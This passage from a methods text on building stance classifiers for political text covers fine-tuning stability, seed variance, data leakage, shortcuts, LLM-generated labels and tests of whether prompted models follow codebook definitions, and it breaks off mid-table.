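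Melnyk and colleagues' results on political text agree with this, although they tested only one dataset. Two experts labeled US senators' tweets as being about a problem, a solution or something else. Their kappa was 0.84, but they disagreed on 359 of the 3,467 training tweets. The researchers trained classifiers on one expert's labels, with and without the disputed tweets. Leaving those tweets out made almost no difference for the smaller model, BERTweet. For a larger BERT, it raised F1 against the other expert's test labels from 0.810 to 0.836 but barely changed F1 against the first expert's labels. The larger model had probably learned some of the first expert's habits from the disputed tweets, even though the researchers used early stopping.

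### When longer training helps

Other researchers have argued that three epochs are too few. Fine-tuning the large version of BERT on a small dataset sometimes fails completely, with the classifier doing no better than always picking the most common label. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, tested the usual explanation, a shortage of examples, by cutting three benchmark datasets to 1,000 examples each and training with 25 random seeds. With three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they gave the small datasets as many updates as the full ones would have received, only one run failed across the three tasks. For the largest dataset, that meant about 300 passes through the same 1,000 examples. Scores were still lower than with the full data, so longer training did not make up for the missing examples.

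Much of the trouble came from Adam, the method that sets the size of each weight update. Adam uses running averages of past gradients, which start at zero and are therefore misleading at first. The original method corrects for this by multiplying the step at update t by

√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t)

Devlin and colleagues left this correction out. Without it, the step is 6.5 times as large as it should be at update 10, 2.4 times at update 189, and 1.2 times at update 1,260. A three-epoch run on 1,000 texts therefore ends while the steps are still much too large.

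Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found the same fault in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*. On an entailment dataset of about 2,500 examples, 48% of their uncorrected runs were less than 55% accurate, which is close to guessing. Longer training also helped after they restored the correction. On datasets cut to 1,000 examples, it raised the average score from 52.2 to 67.5 on one entailment task, from 74.0 to 77.4 on matching questions with the same meaning, and from 89.7 to 90.9 on sentiment. On two datasets with several thousand examples, longer training made almost no difference.

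Mosbach and colleagues also trained for 20 epochs on the entailment dataset, and validation accuracy did not fall, even when training loss was close to zero. They concluded that overfitting is not an issue in fine-tuning. That is true of accuracy on their benchmark, but they did not assess the predicted probabilities, which Dölek and Sadeghzadeh found got worse while F1 held steady. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the model ten times during each run and kept the best version, so their results show that a longer run produces a better classifier at some point, but not that the classifier is best at the last epoch.

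The effect of long training on a stance classifier depends mainly on the number of updates and the quality of the labels. With about 1,000 texts, three epochs are probably too few, especially for a large encoder. Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability in the smaller BERT. With several thousand consistently labelled texts, extra epochs will barely change the predicted labels but will inflate the classifier's confidence. If many labels contain random errors, extra epochs will eventually lower accuracy.

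### How much the random seed matters

Two runs with the same data and settings can produce different classifiers, because the random seed determines the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training texts. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the large BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only these two things, and found that they had about equal effects. The table compares the standard deviation between runs in their results and in newer ones, in points on a 100-point scale.

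| Study | Model and task | Runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues | BERT-large, whether a sentence is grammatical | 625 | 10.1 |
| Dodge and colleagues | BERT-large, entailment | 625 | 6.9 |
| Dodge and colleagues | BERT-large, sentiment, 67,000 training examples | 225 | 0.3 |
| *Persuasion Index* (2026) | RoBERTa, persuasion | 10 | 13.9 |
| *PolERo* (2026) | RoBERTa-large, how politicians evade questions | 3 | 2.4 |
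| Melnyk and colleagues | BERTweet, senators' tweets | 20 | About 1 |
| Dölek and Sadeghzadeh | Turkish BERT, stigma | 20 | 0.6 |
| *Switchcraft* | DistilBERT, choice of AI model | 20 | 0.3 |

The very large standard deviations come from failed runs. In *Persuasion Index*, one of the ten RoBERTa runs had an F1 of zero on the positive label, so complete failures still happen in 2026. Without failures, a standard deviation of one or two points is common. If it is two points, single runs of two equally good classifiers will differ by 5.5 points or more about one time in 20, so a smaller gap is weak evidence that one method is better.

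Picking the best of many runs can raise a score by several points. Dodge and colleagues' best run on entailment had an accuracy of 77.3%, against about 70% in earlier publications that used the same model and training procedure, but they chose it from 625 runs by its score on only 277 validation examples. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing the best of too many runs on the validation set lowered the expected test score, and they recommend five or ten runs.

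Averaging over seeds does not remove the error from a small test set. Dölek and Sadeghzadeh give a 95% interval of 73.3% to 73.8% for their average macro-F1. That interval covers only the variation between seeds, because all 20 runs used the same 1,204 test posts. An accuracy of 74% on that many posts has a sampling error of ±2.5 points.

Newer encoders still need repeated runs. *Avey-B* (2026) compares several encoders over ten seeds per setting. ModernBERT had good median scores but was unstable on some reading comprehension, entity recognition and search tasks. On the three sentence classification tasks, which are closer to stance detection, its standard deviation was at most about half a point. Among the smaller encoders, RoBERTa was the steadiest overall. *TabiBERT* (2025) introduces a Turkish model of the ModernBERT type and originally compared it with an older Turkish BERT using one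 run each. When the researchers repeated the closest comparisons with five seeds, leads of less than one point were about as large as the variation between runs.

### Early stopping and other remedies

Early stopping means ending a run when the validation score stops improving. Melnyk and colleagues checked macro-F1 after every epoch, stopped after three epochs without a gain, and kept the version with the highest score. The choice of score can change which version is kept. In Dölek and Sadeghzadeh's average curves, validation loss was best at epoch 4 and macro-F1 at epoch 15. Macro-F1 is the better criterion if the researcher needs only labels, and temperature scaling can correct the probabilities afterwards. Dodge and colleagues instead use "early stopping" to mean abandoning unpromising runs. With enough computing time for 20 full runs on one task, their best plan was to start 41, check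 them after 30% of the training, and finish only 11.

Warm-up protects the pretrained weights at the start of training, when the new head is still random. The learning rate, which scales each update, rises from zero over the first 6% to 20% of updates and then usually falls back to zero. This schedule depends on the planned number of epochs, so stopping a 20-epoch run at epoch 4 is different from training for four epochs. At epoch 4, the learning rate is still near its peak in the 20-epoch run but has reached zero in the four-epoch run.

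Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update to keep the weights from growing too large. At common settings (a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.01), it shrinks them by at most 0.025% over 1,260 updates, so Zhang and colleagues unsurprisingly saw no noticeable benefit. Guo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay improved the calibration of an image network even after accuracy had stopped improving.

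Label smoothing addresses overconfidence more directly, by setting the target probability of the correct label a little below 1. Dölek and Sadeghzadeh combined it with several other measures, including stronger weight decay and freezing the lowest four layers. Under their earlier settings, validation loss had risen by 2.06 from its lowest point by epoch 20, and under the new ones it rose by only 0.30. The best macro-F1 barely changed, from 75.9% to 75.8%. The measures improved the probabilities but not the labels, and the comparison does not show which of them caused the improvement.

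### What to ask of a published classifier

Researchers who publish a classifier should report its training loss, validation loss and validation macro-F1 for every epoch, and state which epoch they kept and why. If training loss stays near 0.69 with two balanced labels, or 1.10 with three, the run has failed and the classifier does no better than chance. If macro-F1 is still rising at the last epoch, the training was too short. If validation loss rises while macro-F1 stays flat, the predicted labels are usable but the probabilities need temperature scaling. A falling macro-F1 suggests that the classifier is memorising wrong labels in the training data.

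Researchers should also train with at least five seeds and report the test score of every run, including the runs that failed. The average and standard deviation show how good the method is, but researchers will probably label the full collection with only one of the classifiers, so readers also need that classifier's score. For an audit, it is worth labeling the whole collection with the classifier from each run and comparing the shares of texts for and against each target, because two classifiers with the same macro-F1 can make different mistakes and give different shares.

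## How the choice of training data shapes a classifier

A test score, even one averaged over many seeds, describes only texts like those in the test set. Researchers usually take the test set from the same collection as the training set, but an audit may need labels for texts from somewhere else. In *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026), a study of polarising news, a BERT classifier scored a macro-F1 of 0.938 on the political direction of articles from its own collection. On 99 articles that an expert chose from two outlets not in the training data, its F1 was 0.746. The margin of error with 99 articles is about ±0.09, roughly half the drop of 0.19.

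### Leakage between training and test texts

Leakage means that information about the test texts reaches the classifier during training, which makes the test easier than real use. Duplicates are the simplest case. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test tweets are retweets of training tweets, and the classifier gets all of those right and 80% of the other 700. Its measured accuracy is then 0.86, but its accuracy on new tweets is 0.80. Copies of a tweet often differ in the retweet mark, user names or links, so Bucher and Martini deleted these from the Kavanaugh tweets before merging identical texts.

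Combining public datasets creates the same problem on a larger scale, because several of them may contain the same articles. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, gathered 12 datasets of American texts labelled left, centre or right. To find overlaps, they deleted everything except letters, lowercased the text, and compared titles and bodies. They did not train on one dataset and test on another if the two shared a sizeable part of their texts (they treated an overlap of less than 10% as negligible).

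It is harder to spot when training and test data share authors. Griswold and colleagues collected 20,442 tweets by members of Congress, about 38 per member. They held back a fifth of the tweets for evaluation, not a fifth of the members, so most members probably have tweets in both the training and evaluation sets. Since the label is the member's party, a classifier could do well by recognising Nancy Pelosi's habitual phrases, whatever a particular tweet says about Biden. Their test sample of tweets by ordinary users largely avoids this problem because every tweet in it has a different author.

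Chatbot audits have a similar problem with questions. In the example audit, each chatbot answers every question in 20 wordings. A random split would put about 16 of a chatbot's 20 answers to a question in the training set and four in the test set, and the classifier could then identify the question and predict its usual label. To prevent this, the researcher puts all the answers to a question on the same side of the split. The same rule works for authors, outlets and topics.

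### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the classifier is meant to measure. In news articles, the most common shortcut is the outlet. Chun, Choi and Kwon, in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, point out that researchers often label an article solely by the source that published it. A classifier can then get the label right by recognising the source's standard closing line or house spelling.

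An outlet's rating is also a rough label for any single article. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) uses a corpus in which a human annotator judged the leaning of each article from Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. All three had published many centrist articles. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) found much closer agreement between outlet and article ratings on AllSides, which rates both. According to Volf and Simko, the two ratings differed for only 3.11% of articles. This figure may be low because reviewers who know an article's outlet tend to give the article the same rating, but neither study tests this.

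Labels based on outlet ratings are most obviously wrong for articles that have nothing to do with politics. One of Volf and Simko's 12 datasets takes its labels from the ratings of news outlets, so a football report from a left-leaning outlet counts as a left-wing text. A model that detects political texts classified only 33% of the articles in this dataset as political. Volf and Simko read examples of the rest and confirmed that most were about other things. They then deleted the articles that the model was most confident were not political.

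Researchers can remove some shortcuts by hand. Burnham and colleagues deleted outlet names from article headings and dates from the start of event records before training Political DEBATE. Baly and colleagues instead changed the training procedure to discourage the classifier from modelling the source, and found that giving it background information about the outlet made its predictions more accurate. Chatbot answers have no outlet, so an auditor who applies a news classifier to them loses whatever accuracy came from recognising one.

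Classifiers can also use individual words as shortcuts. *Beyond the Surface* (Wessel and Horych, 2024) found that classifiers for media bias give disproportionate weight to rare words with strong connotations, and that their judgements become inconsistent when the text mentions a different group or person. An auditor can check for this by swapping names. A classifier trained on stance towards Biden should label "Biden's plan will wreck the economy" as "against". If it gives the same label to "Trump's plan will wreck the economy", it is probably responding to "wreck" and ignoring the target.

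### Sentiment as a possible shortcut

A classifier can rely on a shortcut without a lower F1 score, so researchers have looked for other ways to detect shortcuts. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared the left, centre and right labels that GPT-4o-mini, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B gave to articles with those given by AllSides' experts. The fine-tuned model had the highest macro-F1 at 0.72, against 0.55 for Llama and 0.50 for the untuned GPT-4o-mini. Chatterjee then examined how strongly each set of labels depended on the article's sentiment towards its topics.

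Llama scored the sentiment, and Chatterjee coded the labels as 0 for left, 1 for centre and 2 for right. The estimation method, double machine learning, uses an article's list of topics to predict its label and, separately, its sentiment. It subtracts both predictions from the actual values and fits a line to what remains. The slope measures how much the label changes with sentiment among articles on similar topics.

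The conference version of the study used 1,265 articles. Among those about foreign affairs, articles with more positive sentiment tended to receive more left-wing labels, but the effect was statistically significant only for the fine-tuned model. Chatterjee concluded that fine-tuning had taught the model a stronger link between sentiment and ideology than the one in human judgement, and that F1 could not reveal this.

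An expanded version with 9,830 articles reverses much of this. For each standard deviation of more positive sentiment towards Donald Trump, labels moved right by 0.043 of a category for the experts, 0.045 for the fine-tuned model, 0.086 for the untuned GPT-4o-mini and 0.106 for Llama. Chatterjee now concludes that untuned models exaggerate the effect of sentiment and that fine-tuning brings it closer to the human level. The larger sample deserves more weight, since some topic groups in the conference version had as few as 21 articles. The expanded version no longer supports the claim that the most accurate model relied on a shortcut.

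Both versions share two weaknesses. Llama supplied the sentiment scores as well as one set of labels, so its tendency to link the two may account for part of its large effect. The analysis also does not control for the outlet. A model that recognised Fox News articles would appear to respond to positive sentiment about Trump even if that sentiment did not affect its labels.

### Class balance

The mix of labels in the training set affects which label a classifier chooses when a text is unclear. If half the training texts oppose a policy but only a tenth of the corpus does, the classifier will output "against" too often. Researchers can correct its probabilities with Bayes' rule:

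new p(label) ∝ p(label) × (share of label in corpus / share of label in training set)

If "against" makes up half of the training set but a tenth of the corpus, a researcher can correct the classifier's probabilities by multiplying each one by the label's share in the corpus divided by its share in the training set. For a text with a probability of 0.80 for "against" and 0.20 for the alternative, the corrected weights are 0.80 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.16 and 0.20 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.36. The probability of "against" falls to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 0.31, and the label changes. The correction requires calibrated probabilities and assumes that texts with the same label are alike in both sets. The researcher also needs to know the label shares in the corpus, which usually means having people label a random sample of it.

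A training set can be balanced overall but unbalanced within each kind of text. In the datasets that Volf and Simko combined, every text labelled "centre" is a news article, except for fewer than 200 short statements written by GPT-4. No tweet, podcast description or party platform has that label. A classifier trained on this mixture could learn that only news-style writing is centrist, and would then tend to place a moderate chatbot answer on the left or the right.

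### How many labelled examples are enough

Bucher and Martini trained RoBERTa-large on random samples of 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 texts from each of their four collections and tested every version on 200 texts. Macro-F1 rose quickly, then began to level off between 200 and 500 examples. With more than 200 training examples, RoBERTa beat BART, an entailment model with no training on the task, on all four collections. On parties' positions towards the EU, accuracy was high even with the smallest samples, but only because the classifier always chose the most common label.

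The number of examples per label is a better guide to whether there is enough training data than the total number of examples. In the EU collection, a random sample of 200 texts contains about 17 neutral ones, and one of 500 contains about 44. In the study by Wang and colleagues, RoBERTa's accuracy in classifying 20 kinds of COVID-19 policy was still rising between 500 and 1,000 examples. For stance towards one target with three labels, 500 texts are probably enough if each label makes up at least a fifth of them.

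Fine-tuning a large language model on too few examples can make it perform worse than it did before. The table shows the macro-F1 that Chatterjee measured for GPT-4o-mini on the AllSides articles after three epochs.

| Training articles | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 |
| 150 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 |
| 2,000 | 0.69 |

Training for ten epochs on the 150 articles did not help (0.28). Chatterjee gives only one score per setting, so the dip at 300 may be partly chance, but the gain between 300 and 1,000 is far too large to be chance.

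Entailment classifiers need fewer examples because the hypothesis already expresses part of the label's meaning. Burnham and colleagues tested whether Political DEBATE could identify answers about liberty and rights among responses to a survey question on what democracy means. Llama 3.1 did well without training (an MCC of 0.74) and at first beat both sizes of Political DEBATE. The large version was significantly better than Llama after training on 25 randomly chosen answers, and the small version was after 50.

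The second task was to find tweets that play down the threat of COVID-19. An earlier team had trained an encoder on about 2,000 tweets, trying 30 settings, and reached an MCC of 0.66. The large Political DEBATE model reached 0.67 with 10 tweets and 0.69 with 25. The small model did not catch up even with 100. The concept covers opposition to masks, comparisons with flu and claims of faked death counts, so a single short hypothesis describes it poorly.

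### Which texts to label

A random sample is the simplest choice and the only one that represents the whole corpus without adjustment, but it contains few examples of rare labels. If 7% of tweets support the government, 300 random tweets will include about 21 supportive ones.

A stratified sample divides the corpus into groups and takes a set number of texts from each. In the example audit, 50 questions and 10 chatbots make 500 combinations with 20 answers each. A random sample of 500 answers would miss about 36% of the combinations, while a stratified sample could take one from each. The researcher cannot stratify by human labels that don't exist yet, but can use a prompted model's provisional labels to find more texts that probably take a side. To estimate the share of each label in the corpus, the researcher then has to weight each text to offset its higher or lower chance of selection.

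In active learning, the researcher trains a first classifier on a small random sample, applies it to the unlabelled texts, has people label the ones it was least certain about, and trains again. Most of the new labels therefore go to texts near the boundary between labels. Human coders often disagree on these texts too, so the labels contain more errors. The method also skips texts that the classifier mislabels confidently, such as a kind of sarcasm that was missing from the first sample. The test set still has to be random, because a score on texts chosen for their difficulty is a poor estimate of performance on the whole corpus.

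### Party affiliation as a label for stance

When texts come from politicians, their party can serve as the stance label, so no one has to label the texts by hand. Griswold and colleagues checked this label by hand-scoring 200 of the tweets by members of Congress, and the scores correlated with party at 0.87. If the scores and party were both two-way labels with even splits, that correlation would mean party gave the wrong stance for about 6.5% of the tweets.

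Some of the errors follow a pattern. The researchers coded Justin Amash and Paul Mitchell as Republicans although both had left the party by the end of the period. Amash had voted to impeach Trump, and Mitchell had left over Trump's refusal to accept his defeat. Under this coding, any criticism of Trump in their tweets counts as support for him.

The researchers also collected tweets by ordinary users. Two people scored each tweet from −1 to 1 for its stance towards Biden or Trump, and the researchers averaged the two scores. Agreement was high (intraclass correlation of 0.85). The test set had 250 tweets that mentioned only Biden, 250 that mentioned only Trump, and 126 that mentioned both. The researchers used another 250 tweets per candidate for tuning, 200 of them for training.

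Before tuning, GPT-4o was clearly the best, with scores that correlated with the hand-coded stance at 0.78. SiEBERT, a RoBERTa model that other researchers had trained on sentiment, had its highest correlation, 0.54, on tweets that mentioned only Biden. The untuned DeBERTa entailment classifier did worse. VADER, a program that adds up scores for positive and negative words, had a correlation of −0.1 with stance towards Biden on tweets that mentioned both candidates. A pure sentiment model gives such a tweet a single score, which cannot be right for both candidates if the author prefers one of them.

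The researchers then tuned each model in two ways, separately for Biden and Trump. In-target tuning used the same kind of label as the test, and cross-target tuning used the other kind. For ordinary users' tweets, in-target tuning used hand-coded stance labels and cross-target tuning used party labels.

| Model | After tuning on hand-coded stance | After tuning on party |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | No significant gain | Significant gain |
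| SiEBERT | No significant gain, possibly worse on some tweets | No significant gain |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Larger gain | Smaller gain |
| GPT-4o | Larger gain, best model overall | Smaller gain |

Griswold and colleagues conclude that a good proxy label can sometimes work better than hand-coded stance labels. But by their description of the splits, the party labels covered about 3,500 training tweets about Biden and 9,600 about Trump, compared with 200 hand-coded tweets for each. DeBERTa may have done better with party labels only because it had many times more examples. The results support using thousands of proxy labels to train a small encoder when only 200 hand-coded ones are available, but they do not show that party is the better label when the numbers are equal.

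On the politicians' tweets, where the test label was party, tuning on party greatly improved every model, while tuning on hand-coded stance made the encoders worse. Part of the improvement may not come from judging stance better. Hand-coded stance correlates with party at only 0.87, so a model that does much better than that must be using other clues to the author's party.

When the researchers reduced all scores to positive or negative, party tuning beat stance tuning for GPT-3.5 and the encoders, which is unsurprising because party labels also have only two values. For GPT-4o, the two did not differ significantly. GPT-4o did nearly as well without tuning when the prompt included four example tweets or asked it to explain its first score, and several of the differences from the tuned version were not significant. Tuning helped most on tweets that mentioned both candidates.

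### Labels from a language model

Synthetic labels, which a large language model produces, cost far less than human ones. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) tested the effect of training an encoder on them. Two small versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, labelled up to 5,000 training texts per task using a prompt with three examples. Lu and Smith then trained RoBERTa five times on each set of labels and compared it with RoBERTa trained on human labels.

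The four tasks were to classify film reviews by sentiment, products on Indian shopping sites by category, sentences from party manifestos, and tweets by whether they contain hate speech or offensive language. Lu and Smith describe the manifesto task as stance detection, but its labels record whether a sentence is about the past, the present or the future, so none of the four tasks measures political stance.

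All the classifiers were about 93% accurate on film reviews. The table shows macro-F1 on the other three tasks and, for two of them, the agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) between the five runs.

| Training labels | Products, F1 | Manifestos, F1 | Manifestos, alpha | Offensive tweets, F1 | Offensive tweets, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
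| Qwen 7B | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 7B, human labels where the model was least certain | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 7B, human labels where repeated answers differed | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

On the manifestos, all five runs gave the same label to 82% of the sentences after training on human labels, but to only 30% after training on labels from Qwen 7B. A researcher who trained a single classifier on Qwen's labels would have obtained different labels for many sentences with another seed. The errors were concentrated in the rarer labels, on which both Qwen and RoBERTa did badly. Adding synthetic examples also stopped helping sooner than adding human-labelled ones.

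Lu and Smith explain the early plateau by splitting the classifier's error into two parts. Let P be the true probabilities of the labels for a text, P_S the probabilities that describe the language model's labelling, and P̂ those of the trained classifier. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

expected KL(P ‖ P̂) ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + expected KL(P_S ‖ P̂)

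The first term is the language model's own error, which adding more synthetic labels does not reduce. The second term is the error from learning on a limited sample, which shrinks as the training set grows.

The approximation is poor when the language model is far from the truth. Suppose a type of text has a true probability of 0.9 of being "against", and the language model gives it 0.6 and the classifier 0.5. The divergence is 0.23 between the truth and the language model and 0.02 between the language model and the classifier. These add up to 0.25, but the actual divergence between the truth and the classifier is 0.37. The formula underestimates it because a small error by the classifier adds more divergence when the language model has already moved the classifier away from the truth. This agrees with Lu and Smith's suggestion, which they do not prove, that errors in the labels amplify the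 variation between runs.

They tried two remedies, both of which replace some synthetic labels with human ones. The first ranks the texts by entropy, which measures the uncertainty of the language model's answer:

H = −Σ p(label) × log p(label)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and highest when all the labels are equally likely. Lu and Smith replaced the synthetic labels of the 5% or 25% of texts with the highest entropy. This form of active learning barely improved F1, probably because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

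In the second remedy, the model labels each text several times with different examples in the prompt, and a human label replaces the model's wherever its answers differ. This closed more than 90% of the F1 gap on the manifestos and the offensive tweets. The runs still disagreed on the tweets, and the method multiplies the labelling cost. Lu and Smith do not report how many texts needed a human label. If it was a large share, much of the gain comes from having more human labels.

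Synthetic labels worked better in another study. *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* trained a media bias classifier on more than 48,000 examples, using the majority label of three language models. The classifier beat each of the three models by 5 to 9% in MCC, and on two test collections it came close to or beat a classifier trained on human labels. A majority vote removes errors that only one model makes, and a classifier tends to average out errors that have no pattern. Neither corrects a mistake that all three models share, such as a consistent misreading of one party's vocabulary. Lu and Smith's results come from single small models, so the risk is probably lower than they suggest for someone who uses several large ones.

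### Dropping texts on which humans and a model disagree

Some researchers use a language model to check human labels rather than replace them. Burnham and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o relabel every document in the collection used to build Political DEBATE, and dropped each document on which the model disagreed with the original label. To check this filter, they reviewed 400 of GPT-4o's labels by hand and agreed with 92.5% of them. Of the other 30 documents, they judged that 16 could be read either way and that GPT-4o had mislabelled 14.

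The filter removes human labeling errors, as intended, but it also removes ambiguous documents and clear ones that GPT-4 mislabels. The documents GPT-4 mislabels are likely to include texts that depend on context or on a group's own vocabulary, which are the examples a classifier most needs. The filter keeps documents that humans and GPT-4 mislabel in the same way.

Because the test documents went through the same filter, the test scores are probably too high for ordinary text. For example, suppose a classifier is right on 95% of 800 clear documents and 50% of 200 ambiguous ones, so its accuracy is 0.86. If the filter keeps all the clear documents and half of the ambiguous ones, the same classifier's accuracy on the remaining 900 is 0.90. Burnham and colleagues left GPT-4o out of their comparison because it had helped to select the labels. The filter may also favour other models that tend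 to make the same mistakes as GPT-4o, and it puts any model that is right where GPT-4o is wrong at a disadvantage. A fairer design would filter only the training set and have people decide the labels of the disputed test documents.

### Tests on new targets and topics

The most direct test of whether a classifier works on a new target is to keep all texts about that target out of training. For Political DEBATE, Burnham and colleagues chose some hypotheses at random and put every document paired with them in the test set, along with their reworded versions. Both sizes of the model did better overall on this test than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B.

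The hardest part of the test consisted of quote tweets, in which one person comments on another's tweet and a judge has to attribute each opinion to the right author. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an MCC of 0.29, the small Political DEBATE model 0.62 and the large one 0.88. A general entailment model the same size as the large one correlated negatively with the correct labels. Burnham and colleagues attribute their models' lead to training on such documents. The result therefore shows transfer to new statements about a familiar kind of text, which is easier than transfer to a new kind of text.

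Volf and Simko designed their experiments around that harder test. In the leave-one-out version, they trained on all the datasets except one and tested on that one. In the leave-one-in version, they trained on a single dataset and tested on the others. They found that existing classifiers of political leaning, most of which had been trained on a single source such as news articles or tweets, do poorly on kinds of text that differ from their training data.

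Griswold and colleagues tuned their models separately for Biden and Trump, so their results do not show whether a classifier trained on one candidate works for the other. An auditor can run a similar test on chatbot answers by training on 40 of the 50 questions and testing on the other ten, then rotating the ten until every question has been tested once. If macro-F1 is 0.85 when the answers are split at random and 0.60 when they are split by question, the classifier is usable for further answers to the same 50 questions but not for a question about a new policy.

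## How prompted models err as political judges

An encoder classifier learns its faults from the texts it is fine-tuned on. A prompted judge has no such texts to overfit, but its general training leaves it with strong associations, such as which words usually go with "against", what "protest" usually covers, and where a party usually stands on immigration. When an association conflicts with the codebook or the text, the judge tends to make the same mistake each time, so labelling more texts does not average the errors out.

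### Wording and examples

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Prompting and Multi-Agent Methods for LLM-based Stance Detection*, tested 15 language models on 14 stance tasks, most of which use tweets about a named politician or policy. They compared a plain prompt, which gives the target and asks for a label, with prompts that also contain worked examples, each a text with reasoning and a label. The table shows the average F1 of six of the models, out of 100.

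| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt with worked examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.6 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.0 | 77.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.2 | 78.8 | 14.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.3 | 78.6 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.4 | 79.6 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.5 | 83.3 | 6.8 |

The newest models depend much less on the prompt. With worked examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023 comes within seven points of Gemini 3 Flash, but with a plain prompt it is 23 points behind.

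Adding examples to the prompt can also lower a model's score. On tweets about Trump, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82.5 with the plain prompt, 88.0 with one worked example that a person had checked, and 43.9 with examples that a program had chosen. Having several copies of a model debate the label took at least seven calls per text and scored below the best single prompt on every model with complete results.

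In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of bills in the US Congress into policy areas. They separately varied whether the prompt included descriptions of the labels, notes on known difficulties, and examples. One note told the models to put abortion bills under civil rights, as the codebook does, because the models often chose health. The first addition to a bare list of labels brought most of the gain in accuracy, and further additions sometimes lowered it. In more than half of the set-ups, the most accurate prompt contained several titles rather than one, although Hilbig's unusable outputs show that this can fail badly with another model.

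An auditor can measure how sensitive a prompted model is to wording without human labels. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes running the same prompt repeatedly, then running paraphrases of it, and measuring how well the labels agree. In tests on six datasets, minor, realistic changes in wording could make labels unstable. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) calls the agreement between equivalent prompts inter-prompt reliability and finds that it drops on tasks that require interpretation. Five paraphrases and 200 texts are enough for a first check. Stable labels can still be wrong, since a model may misread a kind of text the same way under every wording.

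### Choosing a prompt on the test set

Researchers often write several prompts, score each on the same labelled texts and keep the best, which overfits the choice of prompt to those texts. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 0.80. On 200 texts, each measured score has a standard error of 0.028, and if the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 0.84 on average. Similar prompts share many errors, so the best score is usually inflated by less than this, but the inflation grows with every prompt tried.

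*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often at least one available combination of model and prompt would lead a researcher to a wrong statistical conclusion. The rate was 96.3% when any model and prompt were allowed, and 66.5% when only the best models were. A researcher who keeps trying prompts until the result looks plausible can therefore reach a wrong conclusion without intending to.

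Tai and Li guarded against this in their work on the reports of political violence in Pakistan. They used 573 development texts to diagnose errors and plan changes to the codebook, then measured the effect on held-out texts without using those results to revise the wording. The gains were larger on the development texts, where F1 rose by 0.17 for the category "other" and 0.09 for "riot", compared with 0.11 and 0.05 on the held-out texts. Reporting only the development scores would have overstated both improvements by more than half.

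A prompt can also fit one model too closely. In a study of politicians' statements about EU summits, Tai and Li reworded one category in the prompt to correct errors by Google's Gemma 4 31B. Gemma's held-out F1 for that category rose by 0.044, but the same wording lowered the macro-F1 of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.035. An auditor who switches to another model therefore has to validate the prompt again, and should report how many prompts they tried.

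### Label names and definitions

Political scientists often define familiar words in unfamiliar ways. One American project counts a rally in support of a politician as a protest, while a widely used coding scheme for international events does not. A model that relies on the usual meaning of "protest" instead of the codebook's definition will give the rally the same label under both, so one of the two labels will be wrong.

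Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, designed seven tests of whether a model applies a codebook's written definitions. Four need no human labels. They check whether the model returns only permitted labels, can label a definition copied word for word from the codebook, can label the codebook's own examples, and keeps the same labels when the categories appear in a different order. The other three replace the label names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1, swap the names between definitions, or add an irrelevant exception. For the exception, the researchers wrote in the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added "And we also support elephants" to the document. A model passes only if it changes its label when both additions are present and in no other case.

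The first four tests covered open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Three of the four models recovered definitions and examples well, but all were sensitive to the order of the categories. The two models that went on to the remaining tests did poorly on the elephant exception and lost accuracy when category names were neutral or swapped. Mistral 7B's answers showed how this happens. It labelled a text a rally because "rally" was in the first sentence, although the text met the codebook's definition of a demonstration. It also put a sentence about education spending under support for welfare, a category that explicitly excludes education.

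Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, extended the swapping test. They attached every definition to a different label name and counted how often the model followed the definition and how often it kept the name's original meaning. The tests on Mistral 7B used 1,000 texts and ten rearrangements per codebook, and those on Llama 3.3 70B used 200 texts and one rearrangement per codebook.

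| Codebook | Model | Followed the definition | Kept the name's original meaning | Gave another valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest events | Mistral 7B | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% |
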